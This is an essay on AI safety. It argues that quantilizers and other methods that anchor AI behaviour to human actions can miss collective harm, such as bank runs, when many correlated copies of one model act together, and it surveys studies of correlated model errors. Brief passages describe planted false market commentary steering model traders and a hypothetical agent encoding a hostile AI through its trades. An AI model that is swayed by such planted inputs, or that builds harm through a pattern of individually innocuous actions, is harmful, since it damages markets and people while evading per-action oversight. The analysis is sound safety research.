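# Systemic harm when many agents follow the same human-like strategy

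## Human behaviour as a safety baseline, and harm that outgrows the crowd

A depositor who withdraws her savings from a bank harms nobody, because the bank keeps some cash on hand for such withdrawals. If several thousand depositors do the same on one day, the cash runs out and the bank can close, even if it was sound that morning. No single depositor did anything unusual. On roads and in stock markets too, an action that is harmless from one person can do great damage when many people take it at once.

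Societies cope with this fairly well, mostly because people differ. They hear the news at different times and disagree about what it means, and on an ordinary day only a few of them want their money back. Software agents may not vary in this way. If thousands of households let copies of one AI model manage their savings, the copies may all make the same decision in the same minute. This poses a difficulty for AI safety proposals that rely on keeping a system close to human behaviour, because the record of tolerable human behaviour comes from a world in which few people acted alike at the same moment.

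### Quantilizers

The quantilizer is the simplest of these proposals to state. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, as a replacement for the expected utility maximizer. A maximizer scores every possible action by the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probability, and takes the action with the highest score, but the score leaves things out. Taylor's abstract, as printed in MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a maximizer whose task is to win money on the stock market and which has no regard for whether it causes a crash. In that example, one powerful agent causes the crash by following an extreme strategy, whereas a crash that many modest traders cause together is a different problem and harder to foresee.

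A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. The designers assume the base distribution is reasonably safe, and the usual candidate is the set of actions a human might take, each weighted by how likely a human is to take it. If a human takes action *a* with probability p(*a*), the quantilizer takes it with probability p(*a*)/q when it lies inside the top fraction and probability zero when it lies outside. An action that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability.

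As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI assistant manages a household's savings during a week of nervous news about a bank, when 80% of people would leave their money alone, 16% would move it to another account at the same bank, and 4% would withdraw everything. Suppose also that withdrawing has the highest expected utility for the household, since it costs almost nothing and removes a small risk of loss, and that leaving the money alone has the lowest. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best tenth of this distribution. That tenth contains all of the 4% who withdraw and 6 of the 16 percentage points who move accounts, so the assistant withdraws with probability 40% and moves accounts with probability 60%. With q = 1 it would imitate people and withdraw 4% of the time, and with q at 0.04 or below it would always withdraw.

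One argument for using human actions as the base is that people often follow requirements they forget to state. In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) makes this a condition for a good teacher, who may forget to write down a requirement but must then demonstrate it properly. For example, a person asked to make money on the stock market would not mention that crashing the market is forbidden, but would almost certainly avoid crashing it.

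The other argument starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimizes it hard. *Another view of quantilizers*, a January 2016 post, treats the utility function as an estimate that is accurate on average across the base distribution but may be badly wrong elsewhere. An agent that keeps to fairly common actions therefore stays where there is some reason to trust the estimate. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which extends the idea to agents that make a sequence of decisions, also uses the base distribution to mark out where the utility function is reliable, and gives human choices as an example of such a distribution.

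A cost function assigns each action a number, zero or greater, for the harm that the utility function overlooks. One natural choice is how much worse the action leaves the world, by the designers' true values, than doing nothing would have. The designers do not know this function and do not have to write it down. They assume only that its average over the base distribution is tolerable, in other words, that people going about their business do not, on average, cause disasters. From this assumption Taylor derived an upper limit on the quantilizer's expected cost. For q = 0.1, the limit is ten times the expected cost of the base distribution.

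In its usual form this is a per-action cost function, which assigns each action a fixed cost regardless of what other agents do. For example, withdrawing a household's savings has the same cost however long the queue outside the bank is.

MIRI acknowledged in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, where the same agent chooses again and again. By Carey's account, Everitt and colleagues analysed quantilization for multi-step decisions in 2017, and Mishra and colleagues arrived at it independently that year while working on planning. Carey added human demonstrations and tried the method in simulated control tasks and a video game. The *Quantilization* entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, describes the method as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

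The principle behind it is nonetheless in daily use. Developers of language models typically train a model to predict or imitate human text, then train it further to earn a reward. In the second stage they subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference policy, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains is usually the model after supervised training. The resulting model favours high-reward responses more than the reference policy does, but it still gives zero probability to any response that had zero probability under the reference policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the approach behind all the cutting-edge language models of that time and identifies quantilization as a closely related method.

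Cohen and colleagues raise a different objection to the approach. They argue that a model trained to predict people cannot rule out some actions that people would never take, and that a capable reward-seeking agent can exploit the probability the model still assigns to those actions. Their objection concerns imperfect copies of human behaviour, whereas systemic harm could arise even if each agent reproduced a sensible person exactly.

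### When costs stop adding up

C(n) is the total harm when n agents take the same action. The harm is additive if C(n) equals n times C(1), and superadditive if C(n) is greater than that. The following figures are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Kind of harm | 1 agent | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (litter) | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Superadditive, growing with the square of the number (delay on a road) | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
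| Superadditive beyond a threshold (withdrawals from a bank) | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

Litter is the easy case for a per-action cost function, because the total harm grows in proportion to the number of people who litter. If a hundred people each drop a can, they leave a hundred cans, and a fixed penalty per can accounts for all the harm, however large the total.

On the road, one trip alone causes 1 unit of delay, and a hundred trips together cause 10,000. A charge of 1 per trip would cover a hundredth of that damage. The harm is harder to detect by observation at the bank. Up to ten withdrawals do no harm, so even a careful investigator who stopped at ten would conclude that withdrawals are harmless. Human behaviour on ordinary days is evidence from the left-hand side of this table, where few people act at once.

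Economists use the concept of an externality to explain why individuals do not correct such harms by themselves. An externality is the part of an action's cost that falls on others rather than on the agent who takes it. A neighbour who practises the drums at midnight enjoys the practice, while the rest of the building loses sleep. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) notes that such indirect effects are sometimes tiny and become a problem when they are large. Externalities can be purely additive, as with litter, where the total harm is the sum of what each person causes.

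Superadditive harm usually comes with an externality, though. In the road example, 99 drivers each suffer 99 units of delay, for a total of 9,801. When a hundredth driver joins, each suffers 100 and the total rises to 10,000. Her trip adds 199 units, of which she bears 100. The other 99 fall on the drivers who were already there, one unit each, and she has no reason to count them when she decides whether to set out.

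A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. If everyone in the front rows of a concert is standing, anyone who sits down loses sight of the stage, so they all stay standing. They would all see about as well, and be more comfortable, if they all sat. Agents can therefore each act sensibly, given what the others do, and remain stuck in an equilibrium that all of them dislike.

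The effect of a growing crowd depends on how each choice changes the appeal of the same choice to others. Strategic substitutes are choices that become less attractive as more people make them, such as taking a shortcut through side streets, which is worthwhile only until other drivers find it. Strategic complements are choices that become more attractive as more people make them, such as joining the messaging app that one's friends already use. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced the terms in 1985 in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a study of whether a more aggressive move by one firm makes its rivals hold back or push harder.

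The terms "strategic substitute" and "strategic complement" describe incentives, not whether anyone is harmed. Clearing snow from a shared path is a strategic substitute because one neighbour's work gives the others less reason to do it, yet they all benefit. The cases that matter for systemic harm are those in which the crowd does damage. With substitutes, people who expect a crowd stay away, which can limit the damage. This works well when people hold different expectations, but badly when every agent forecasts an empty road by the same method and sets out. Complements lack this limit. Once a bank looks likely to fail, each withdrawal gives the next depositor more reason to withdraw.

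### Three routes to acting alike

A crowd in front of a bank looks the same however it formed, but depositors can get there in quite different ways.

Some people may join the queue at a bank because they see others in it. They know little about the bank's accounts and assume that the people ahead of them know more. Economists call this herding and have studied it since the early 1990s. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes it as an agent discounting its own evidence and relying on the crowd when that evidence is weak. In the extreme form, called an information cascade, successive agents ignore their own evidence because the choices they have seen outweigh it. Agents can herd only if they can observe one another, directly or through reports of what others have done.

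Other depositors may never have seen the queue. They all read the same alarming article and drew the same conclusion. For AI systems, the corresponding term is common response, which means that agents act alike because the same model reads the same input, without observing one another. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, study this in simulated traders, each run by a language model, that all receive the same market commentary. They point out why it matters whether agents err independently. Unrelated mistakes largely cancel, so a bigger crowd is steadier, but adding more agents does not cancel a mistake they all share.

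The remaining route is a shared state, a quantity that every agent watches and that their actions change. For the depositors it might be the bank's published cash reserve, which falls with each withdrawal and alarms whoever checks it next. In markets it is the price, through which traders can affect one another without having to see each other's orders. In the model of Ross and colleagues, the price moves each round in proportion to net buying, and the traders then see the new price and order again. A trader with a rule to sell when the price falls cannot tell from the price alone whether the fall was caused by bad news or by other traders with the same rule.

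Real episodes mix these routes, and so do the simulated markets, where the traders share both a news feed and a price. Distinguishing the routes is still useful, because a precaution against one may do nothing about another. For example, hiding the queue would stop depositors from copying the people in it, but they could still all read the same article.

Suppose the bank in the earlier example of household assistants can pay out a tenth of its depositors in a day. If people decide for themselves, 4% withdraw and the bank can pay them all, but if every household uses the assistant with q = 0.1, about 40% withdraw and it cannot. Each withdrawal is something that one person in twenty-five would have done that week, and a reviewer who examined any one of them would find nothing to object to. What can go wrong when all agents take an action that looks acceptable by human standards, and can any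 cost function on actions be used to detect the harm before it happens?

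## Why a fixed cost per action misses collective harm

Taylor's theorem limits the cost of one quantilizer's actions relative to what a human would have done in the same circumstances. The theorem still holds when there are many quantilizers, but a thousand agents acting together change those circumstances.

### The bound and its proof

Taylor showed that a q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, for any cost function that gives each action a cost of zero or more. The multiplier is 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01, as MIRI noted when it announced the paper.

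A quantilizer is built to take no action more than 1/q times as often as a human does. The expected cost of either one's behavior is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times its cost. Since no cost is negative, each term in the quantilizer's sum is at most 1/q times the matching term in the human's, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the human's.

The savings assistant with q = 0.1 reaches this limit. Suppose a withdrawal costs 1 and every other action costs 0. People withdraw 4% of the time and the assistant withdraws 40% of the time, so the expected cost rises tenfold, from 0.04 to 0.4. Proving a tighter bound would require knowing more about the costs.

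The cap on probabilities is also necessary. Suppose another strategy takes one action more than 1/q times as often as people do. If all the harm comes from that action, the strategy's expected cost exceeds 1/q times the human figure, and designers who do not know which actions are harmful cannot rule this out. Any strategy with the same guarantee must therefore stay within the same cap. Among those strategies, the quantilizer achieves the most utility, because it raises the probabilities of the best actions to the cap and never takes the rest.

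Carey examined when this guarantee is available, using a framework called the robust reward problem. In this framework, an agent's true performance is the sum of an explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward, which they left out. The designers know only that the implicit reward averages at least −k over human demonstrations. The task is to find the strategy with the best guaranteed performance across all implicit rewards that meet this condition.

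The strength of quantilization's guarantee depends on how much the implicit reward can add or subtract. If it can only subtract, as in Taylor's setting, quantilization has the best guarantee, and the expected hidden loss is at most k/q. If it can also add a limited amount, quantilization still has the best guarantee, but a much weaker one. For example, suppose nine tenths of human actions are 5 points better than they look and the remaining tenth are 55 points worse, so the average hidden loss is 1 point. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 might pick only from the worse tenth and lose 55 points. In Taylor's setting, the same average loss would limit its expected loss to 10 points.

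If the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, pure imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. Every other strategy takes some action more often than people do and another less often, and the hidden harm of the one may have been balancing the hidden benefit of the other. (If only the losses have a limit, the best guarantee comes from either plain maximization or plain imitation.)

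Markets may well be a bad case for this. One investor's panic sale does little damage when someone else is looking for bargains, so the average hidden harm across a human population can look small. An agent that ranks selling highest keeps the sales and discards the purchases that would offset them. MIRI's announcement mentions a related weakness, that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

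### Harm in the pattern of actions

In Carey's framework, the implicit reward depends on a single choice by a single agent. Taylor uses two separate games to show what can go wrong with more than one choice. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its utility. The base distribution of human choices is uniform over this range, and the agent has q = 12.5%.

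An agent that quantilizes each game separately names a number between 0.875 and 1 both times. An agent that quantilizes the two games together ranks pairs of numbers by their sum and picks from the top eighth, which are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. It might name 0.6 and 0.95, which the first agent would never do.

Suppose that harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. Two human picks are both that high with probability 1/8 × 1/8, or 1/64. The game-by-game agent's picks always are, so its expected cost is 64 times the human one. The harmful pairs are 1/64 of all pairs and lie entirely within the best eighth, so the joint agent picks one of them one time in eight. Its expected cost is 8 times the human one, which is the theorem's upper limit of 1/q. In exchange, the joint agent gets less utility than the game-by-game agent. Its two numbers add up to about 1.67 on average,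 compared with 1.875 for the game-by-game agent and 1 for a human.

The factor of 64 disappears if costs are additive, meaning that the cost of a pair of actions is the sum of their individual costs. Each game's expected cost is then at most 1/q times the human figure for that game, so the total expected cost is at most 1/q times the human total. Expected costs add whether or not the two choices are related.

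Taylor warned that assuming additivity can be dangerous, and gave a deliberately extreme example. An AI buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base distribution is a coin flip between buying and selling. Elsewhere, a computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. If the trades spell out the code of a hostile AI, the computer launches that AI.

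No single trade in this sequence looks unusual. People would have made each trade with probability one half, so no trade is more than twice as likely as before. Anyone who assumed that the harms of individual trades add up would conclude that the AI does at most twice as much harm as a coin flipper. But all of the harm comes from the pattern of trades, and coin flips would reproduce a program of only 1,000 bits with a probability of one in 2 to the power of 1,000, a number with 302 digits.

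Taylor did not think a real quantilizer would do this. An agent that quantilizes each minute independently cannot spell out a program, and she suspected that independent quantilization is usually not dangerous. The example is an objection to the assumption, and she left open whether some weaker condition on costs would permit independent quantilization while excluding cases like this one. With many agents, the pattern can be less contrived. One such pattern is more than a tenth of depositors withdrawing on the same day, which a thousand agents can produce without any of them planning to.

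### A crowd of quantilizers

Taylor analyzes one agent that acts repeatedly. Extending her result to n agents that act at once is an inference, but the algebra is the same.

Suppose 1,000 households manage their own savings, and quantilizers replace them one household at a time. For the first quantilizer, the other 999 households are a fixed background, and the joint cost varies only with its own action. Taylor's bound therefore applies, and with q = 0.1 the expected joint cost rises at most tenfold. The second replacement again raises it at most tenfold, but from the level reached after the first. If the agents make their random picks independently, the only general guarantee after n replacements is that the expected joint cost has risen by a factor of at most (1/q)^n, which is 100 for two agents and ten billion for ten.

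Every step in this process is consistent with the theorem. The developer of the thousandth assistant could truthfully report that it causes at most ten times the harm a human would cause in its place, but the human in that comparison would be living among 999 quantilizers.

In principle, n quantilizers can be 10^n times as likely to cause harm as n people. This happens if harm occurs only when every household withdraws, which has probability 0.04^n for people and 0.4^n for quantilizers, though both probabilities are tiny for large n. A more realistic case is the bank that can pay out a tenth of its depositors in a day. Suppose it has 1,000 depositors who decide independently. If they are people, about 40 withdraw, and the probability that more than 100 do so is below one in 100 trillion. If they are quantilizers, about 400 withdraw and the bank is practically certain to run out of cash. That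 makes the harm more than 100 trillion times as likely, whereas a reviewer who looked at any one assistant would have estimated a factor of 10.

Many joint costs grow far less than this. Suppose harm arises in pairs, as when each driver on a road delays each of the others a little. The joint cost is then a sum of small terms, each involving two agents. Replacing both people with independent quantilizers multiplies a term by at most 1/q², so for q = 0.1 the total grows at most a hundredfold, however many drivers there are. If harm required three agents to coincide, the limit would be a thousandfold. This too is an inference from Taylor's proof, and it partly supplies the intermediate condition she was looking for. Independent quantilization is tolerable when harm comes from small groups, but it becomes hard to defend when harm requires a large crowd, as a bank failure does.

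Designers could make each agent more cautious. To keep the worst-case multiplier at 10 for 1,000 independent agents, each would need a q of about 0.998. Each agent would then discard only the worst 0.2% of what people do, making it barely distinguishable from one that copies people outright.

Two recent proofs concern agents whose abilities fit together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) showed that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden capability alone, may reach it by combining their abilities. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) likewise concluded that agents individually proven safe can behave unsafely as a group. A bank run needs no such combination, since every depositor does the same simple thing.

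### Exact imitation

At q = 1, a quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and the multiplier is 1 for any number of independent agents. If 1,000 imitators replaced 1,000 people and decided as independently as the people had, imitation would be safe, because about 40 of them would withdraw and the bank would pay them all.

The assumption fails if the imitators' choices coincide more often than human choices do. In the extreme case, 1,000 assistants are copies of one program and share a single random draw. Each withdraws with probability 4%, as a person does, so the expected number of withdrawals is still 40. But either all 1,000 households withdraw or none does, so the bank fails with probability 4% instead of less than one in 100 trillion. A researcher who compared one assistant with one person would find no difference, no matter how many weeks the comparison lasted. How close real copies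 of a model come to this extreme has to be measured.

A fixed cost per action also fails if there are many more imitators than there were people, or if they act much more often, because the baseline cost comes from days when few people withdrew.

Suppose that when n agents take the same action at once, they cause n²/100 units of harm in total. A careful investigator who studies one agent acting alone measures 0.01 units and uses that as the fixed cost per action. Multiplying this cost by 1,000 agents gives a total of 10, but the actual harm is 1,000²/100, or 10,000, which is a thousand times as much.

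The investigator could watch a larger group of agents instead. With 100 agents the true harm is 100, or 1 per agent, and with 1,000 agents it is 10 per agent. The table compares the totals predicted from each of these per-agent figures.

| Fixed price per action | 1 agent | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (correct for 1 agent) | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 (correct for 100 agents) | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
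| 10 (correct for 1,000 agents) | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| True joint cost | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |

Each fixed cost is correct for only one crowd size. Designers worried about many agents acting at once might choose the highest cost, but that would overstate the harm of a lone agent's action a thousandfold. An assistant using that cost would refuse to withdraw money for a house deposit even on a quiet day, when the withdrawal would harm nobody. A cost that varied with the number of agents would avoid this problem, but it would no longer be a fixed cost per action.

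Knowing the average number of withdrawals is not enough to estimate the expected joint cost. Suppose the same joint cost, n²/100 for n withdrawals, applies to the earlier example of 1,000 imitators who each withdraw with probability 4%. If they decide independently, the number who withdraw stays near 40 and the expected joint cost is about 16. If they share one random draw, all of them withdraw with probability 4%, at a joint cost of 10,000, and otherwise none do, so the expected joint cost is 400. The average number of withdrawals is 40 in both cases, so a fixed cost of 0.01 per withdrawal gives an expected total of 0.4 in both.

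Newer methods use the same kind of baseline. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that people already accept as safe and a second policy that has been trained further for reward. It limits how much more often the second policy may take an action than the safe one does, and uses records of the safe policy's past violations to calculate how high this limit can be. The limit plays much the same role as 1/q. The method keeps the expected rate of violations close to a level the user chooses and does not require the cost function to be known.

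Prinster and colleagues state that the argument depends on a stationary environment. An agent does not know how the world will respond to its actions, but it knows exactly how its behaviour would differ from the safe policy's, and they assume this is the only difference between the past and the future. If the situations the agent meets begin to shift, they advise recalibrating or accepting some loss of control over the risk.

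A fixed cost per action is reasonable for the paper's own test problems. In one of them, a language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of biomolecular design, and without the method the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. Whether a sequence is feasible doesn't depend on how many other agents propose it. For a savings assistant, however, the safety records would come from a bank where few customers used the assistant, and each household that installed it would make those records a little less relevant. Recalibration helps only if adoption is slow enough for the bank to collect new records before any damage occurs.

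### Treating everyone's actions as one

Taylor's theorem places no restriction on what counts as an action, so a defender of quantilization can treat the complete list of what all 1,000 agents do as one "action". The joint cost is then an ordinary cost function on such lists, however the agents' choices interact. A system that quantilizes once, over whole lists, again has a multiplier of 1/q. Carey similarly combines choices over time. In tasks that take many steps, an "action" has to mean a whole policy, and the rewards are totals over a complete episode.

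Suppose a joint quantilizer with q = 0.1 ranks possible populations of the bank's households by how many withdraw, since withdrawing is best for each household. If people decide independently, a population of 1,000 typically has between 34 and 46 withdrawals, and the top-ranked tenth of populations average about 50. The bank can easily pay 50 depositors, but it could not pay the 400 who withdrew when each household had its own quantilizer. The drawback of this safety is that about 350 households keep their money in the bank when their own assistants would have withdrawn it.

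The reply is mathematically correct, but it is hard for designers to apply. They need a base distribution for whole populations, including how people's choices are correlated. They can't get this from observing individuals, because a 4% withdrawal rate is consistent with both 40 scattered withdrawals and a small chance that everyone withdraws at once. They also can't assume independence, because human depositors do sometimes run on banks. Suppose runs happen in one week out of a hundred. Those weeks have the most withdrawals, so they all fall in the top tenth of the ranking, and the joint quantilizer picks a run in one week out of ten, which is the largest increase Taylor's bound allows.

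They also need evidence that the average joint cost of human populations is tolerable. Carey had between 380 and 3,835 recorded runs of each of three simulated tasks, and each run was a complete example for the quantilizer to imitate. Carey still cautioned that a system trained on samples only approximates the ideal quantilizer and may not meet the guarantee. In Video Pinball, the only one of the three tasks where the guarantee applied in theory, the quantilizers performed somewhat worse than plain imitation. A country's banking system has only one history, in which each complete example is a whole year or a whole crisis. If a ruinous pattern of behaviour has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, there is about a 60% chance that a fifty-year record doesn't include it.

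Finally, somebody has to choose for everyone. One developer could perhaps do this for all copies of its own assistant, if its customers accepted that the assistant would sometimes not choose what was best for them. Rival developers would each choose separately, and the replacement argument would then apply to developers instead of households. If ten developers each quantilize jointly over their own customers with q = 0.1, independently of one another, the combined worst-case multiplier is ten billion.

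## How alike copies of a human-like model are

Suppose a bank has 1,000 depositors, all copies of a human-like model, and can pay a tenth of them in a day. It survives only if the copies decide about as independently as 1,000 people would. Among people, depositors who panic at any headline about banks are partly offset by others who don't read financial news.

Copies of one model share its habits. If the model gives too much weight to the word "liquidity", a million copies will all make that error when the word appears in the news, and their errors will not offset one another.

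### The risk floor

Suppose N agents each estimate the chance that a bank will fail, and the outcome depends on the average of their estimates. Each agent's error has mean zero and variance σ² (the average squared error). The errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

Each error can be split into two parts, a device that *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses for panels of language models. One part, √ρ × U, is the same for every agent. The other, √(1 − ρ) × ξ, is a separate draw for each agent, and U and ξ both have variance σ². Averaging over N agents leaves the shared part as it was, with variance ρσ². The separate parts partly cancel, and their average has variance (1 − ρ)σ²/N. Adding the two gives

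variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the crowd grows. The second does not contain N at all, and it is the risk floor. With σ² set to 1, the formula gives these values:

| Correlation | 10 agents | 10,000 agents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50005 | 0.5 |

Without correlation, going from ten agents to 10,000 cuts the variance a thousandfold. With ρ = 0.5 it cuts the variance by about 9%, and the next million agents would achieve almost nothing. Another way to put this is to ask how many independent agents would do as well as the N correlated ones. The answer is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which for ρ = 0.5 never exceeds 2. (The formula assumes that errors average out to zero over time. If every agent is also too pessimistic every time, that bias joins the floor in full.)

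The same correlation matters for the 1,000 savings assistants. Their expected joint cost is about 16 if they decide independently and 400 if they share one random draw. Between these extremes, the cost rises linearly with the correlation ρ, to 55 at ρ = 0.1 and 208 at ρ = 0.5, so even a weak correlation more than triples it.

### Copies that choose separately and err together

Real copies of a language model each sample their own answer instead of sharing a random draw, so one might hope they are independent.

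Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested that hope on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up, such as how much coffee the guests at a conference drink. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 openly available models and averaged the answers of teams of up to 30 copies. On any one question, the copies' answers varied independently around their model's usual answer, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But the usual answer was wrong and every copy shared that error, so across questions the errors of two copies correlated at 0.906.

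A team of thirty copies was worth 1.1 independent agents. In the median case, the team's error was 1.7% lower than a single agent's, whereas it would have been 74% to 79% lower if the copies' answers had centred on the truth. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are, increased the spread of answers more than fourfold but changed the team's error by only about 1%. The models were fairly small and had extended reasoning switched off, so the exact figures may not carry over to the strongest systems.

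Independent choices in the bank example can be misleading in the same way. Suppose an assistant withdraws with probability 40% in one week out of ten, when the news has a certain tone, and never withdraws otherwise. Its average withdrawal rate is 4% per week, the same as a person's, and each week every copy makes its own random choice. But in the bad week about 400 of the 1,000 copies withdraw and the bank runs out of cash, even though the correlation between two copies across all weeks is only 0.375. A tester who ran the copies many times on a single week's news would correctly report that they choose independently, but would miss that a change in the news can make many of them withdraw at once.

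In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found much the same when copies traded with one another. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet in a market on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors correlated at about 0.70, which made the ten copies equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. That number hardly changed as the market grew from 5 copies to 40. The ten-copy market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy working alone (70.2%).

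A high correlation between copies is not a fault in itself. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question has ρ = 1, whether it errs on half of all questions or on one in a thousand. The floor is ρσ², so a better model could have more strongly correlated errors and still make the crowd safer, if σ² falls by a larger factor than ρ rises.

### More capable models, more similar trades

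Ross and colleagues measured both quantities by giving 7 language models from different companies the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged five responses per model and scenario, then subtracted the part of each trade that the price gap explained. Trading on that gap, for example by buying a share worth $120 for $100, pushes the price towards the true value, so a market benefits if everyone does it. The researchers then compared the remainders, which reflect each model's response to everything else, for all 21 pairs of models.

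The remainders were more strongly correlated in pairs of more capable models. The researchers measured general capability with an exam-style test and with public votes on chatbots' answers. Capability and whether the two models shared a provider together accounted for 58% of the variation in correlation across pairs using the exam, and 47% using the votes. Sharing a provider made no detectable difference. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of such models could not bring it below 0.010. That corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.5, so the second row of the table above is close to a measured case.

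These results rest on few models. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent, and very few pairs combine models from the same provider. Averaging five responses also removes some of the randomness, so single trades by single agents would probably correlate less. Some of the remaining correlation may come from sensible trading, such as a reasonable response to a trend.

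Ross and colleagues then built a market for one share, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They started with traders who placed random orders and gradually replaced them with copies of a single model. The copies' agreement helped because their information was accurate, and the price followed the true value more closely each time more of them were added. When all the traders were models, the price was off by an average of 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. The model that traded most aggressively on mispricing did best.

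In a second version, every trader read eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed true value was 25% to 30% too high and telling traders to use a lower one. Each additional model trader then made the price less accurate. With only model traders, the average error reached five to seven times that of a market of random traders. With mixed, harmless comments, every order moved the price in the right direction. With the false comments, only 42% of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models tested, did.

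This clearly demonstrates common response, since the damage came from one shared input. It is weaker evidence that models are worse than people. The random traders could not read the commentary, so it could not mislead them, and the experiment had no human traders, who might also have been misled. Ross and colleagues also did not vary the size of the crowd, which they say still needs to be tested. Models have been misled in other setups too. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) found that three other models each sold a whole position in response to one fake headline.

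### Where the sameness comes from

The finding about providers conflicts with a much larger study. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, using only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, a pair picked the same wrong one 60% of the time, compared with one third for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often than others, by about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. A shared base architecture added 8 points where the researchers could check it.

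Kim and colleagues are the better guide on this point because they compared tens of thousands of pairs of models, while the other study compared 21. Buying models from several companies probably adds some variety, but not much. Both studies found that the more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes coincided, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a measure that adjusts for chance agreement.

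One likely reason is that rival developers train on much the same text. Another is preference training, in which a model is shown pairs of answers, one marked as better, and learns to produce answers more like the better ones. Begin and colleagues examined this by comparing versions of open models from just before and just after preference training. In Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. In a third pair of models it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but this is weaker evidence because the earlier version did barely better than guessing, and independent guesses are uncorrelated.

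Begin and colleagues call preference training the cause of sameness. This seems fair for copies of one model, at least on their single benchmark, a set of questions that tempt people into popular misconceptions. Their results do not show that preference training makes rival companies' models resemble one another, because they measured a correlation of 0.40 between different model families but did not compare those families before and after the training. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a study of models that play many different characters, more cautiously calls this kind of training a "plausible, though unproven" contributor to the lack of variety it found.

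We should expect any method that favours high-scoring actions to narrow the range of actions an agent takes somewhat. A quantilizer does this by design, so copies of the savings assistant become more alike as q falls, even if the week's news is the only input they share.

### Hard questions or shared habits

Models' errors can correlate because some questions are harder than others, so a high correlation does not prove that the models share peculiar habits. Suppose two models each answer 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones correctly, on a test with equal numbers of both, so that each scores 70%. Their errors correlate at about 0.3 across the whole test even if they are independent within each half.

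In a forecasting study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 questions about real events to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. But two forecasters who answer "50%" to every question have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome makes both of them wrong in the same direction. Part of the 0.77 must therefore come from the unpredictability of events, and the comparison with humans does not correct for this because the human figures come from different questions.

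Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) examined this objection most carefully, in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They reanalysed the leaderboards from the study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg had also worked on. They fitted a standard statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Once they allowed questions to differ in difficulty, the excess correlation shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

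That would nearly settle the matter if anyone knew how hard the questions really were. Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that all the models get wrong because of a shared habit looks like a hard question. This effect can be large. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations almost vanished, and they returned as the researchers added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible notion of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. They concluded that some of the similarity was real on the leaderboard with more varied models, because those models clustered by developer, but they could not tell whether the same was true on the other leaderboard.

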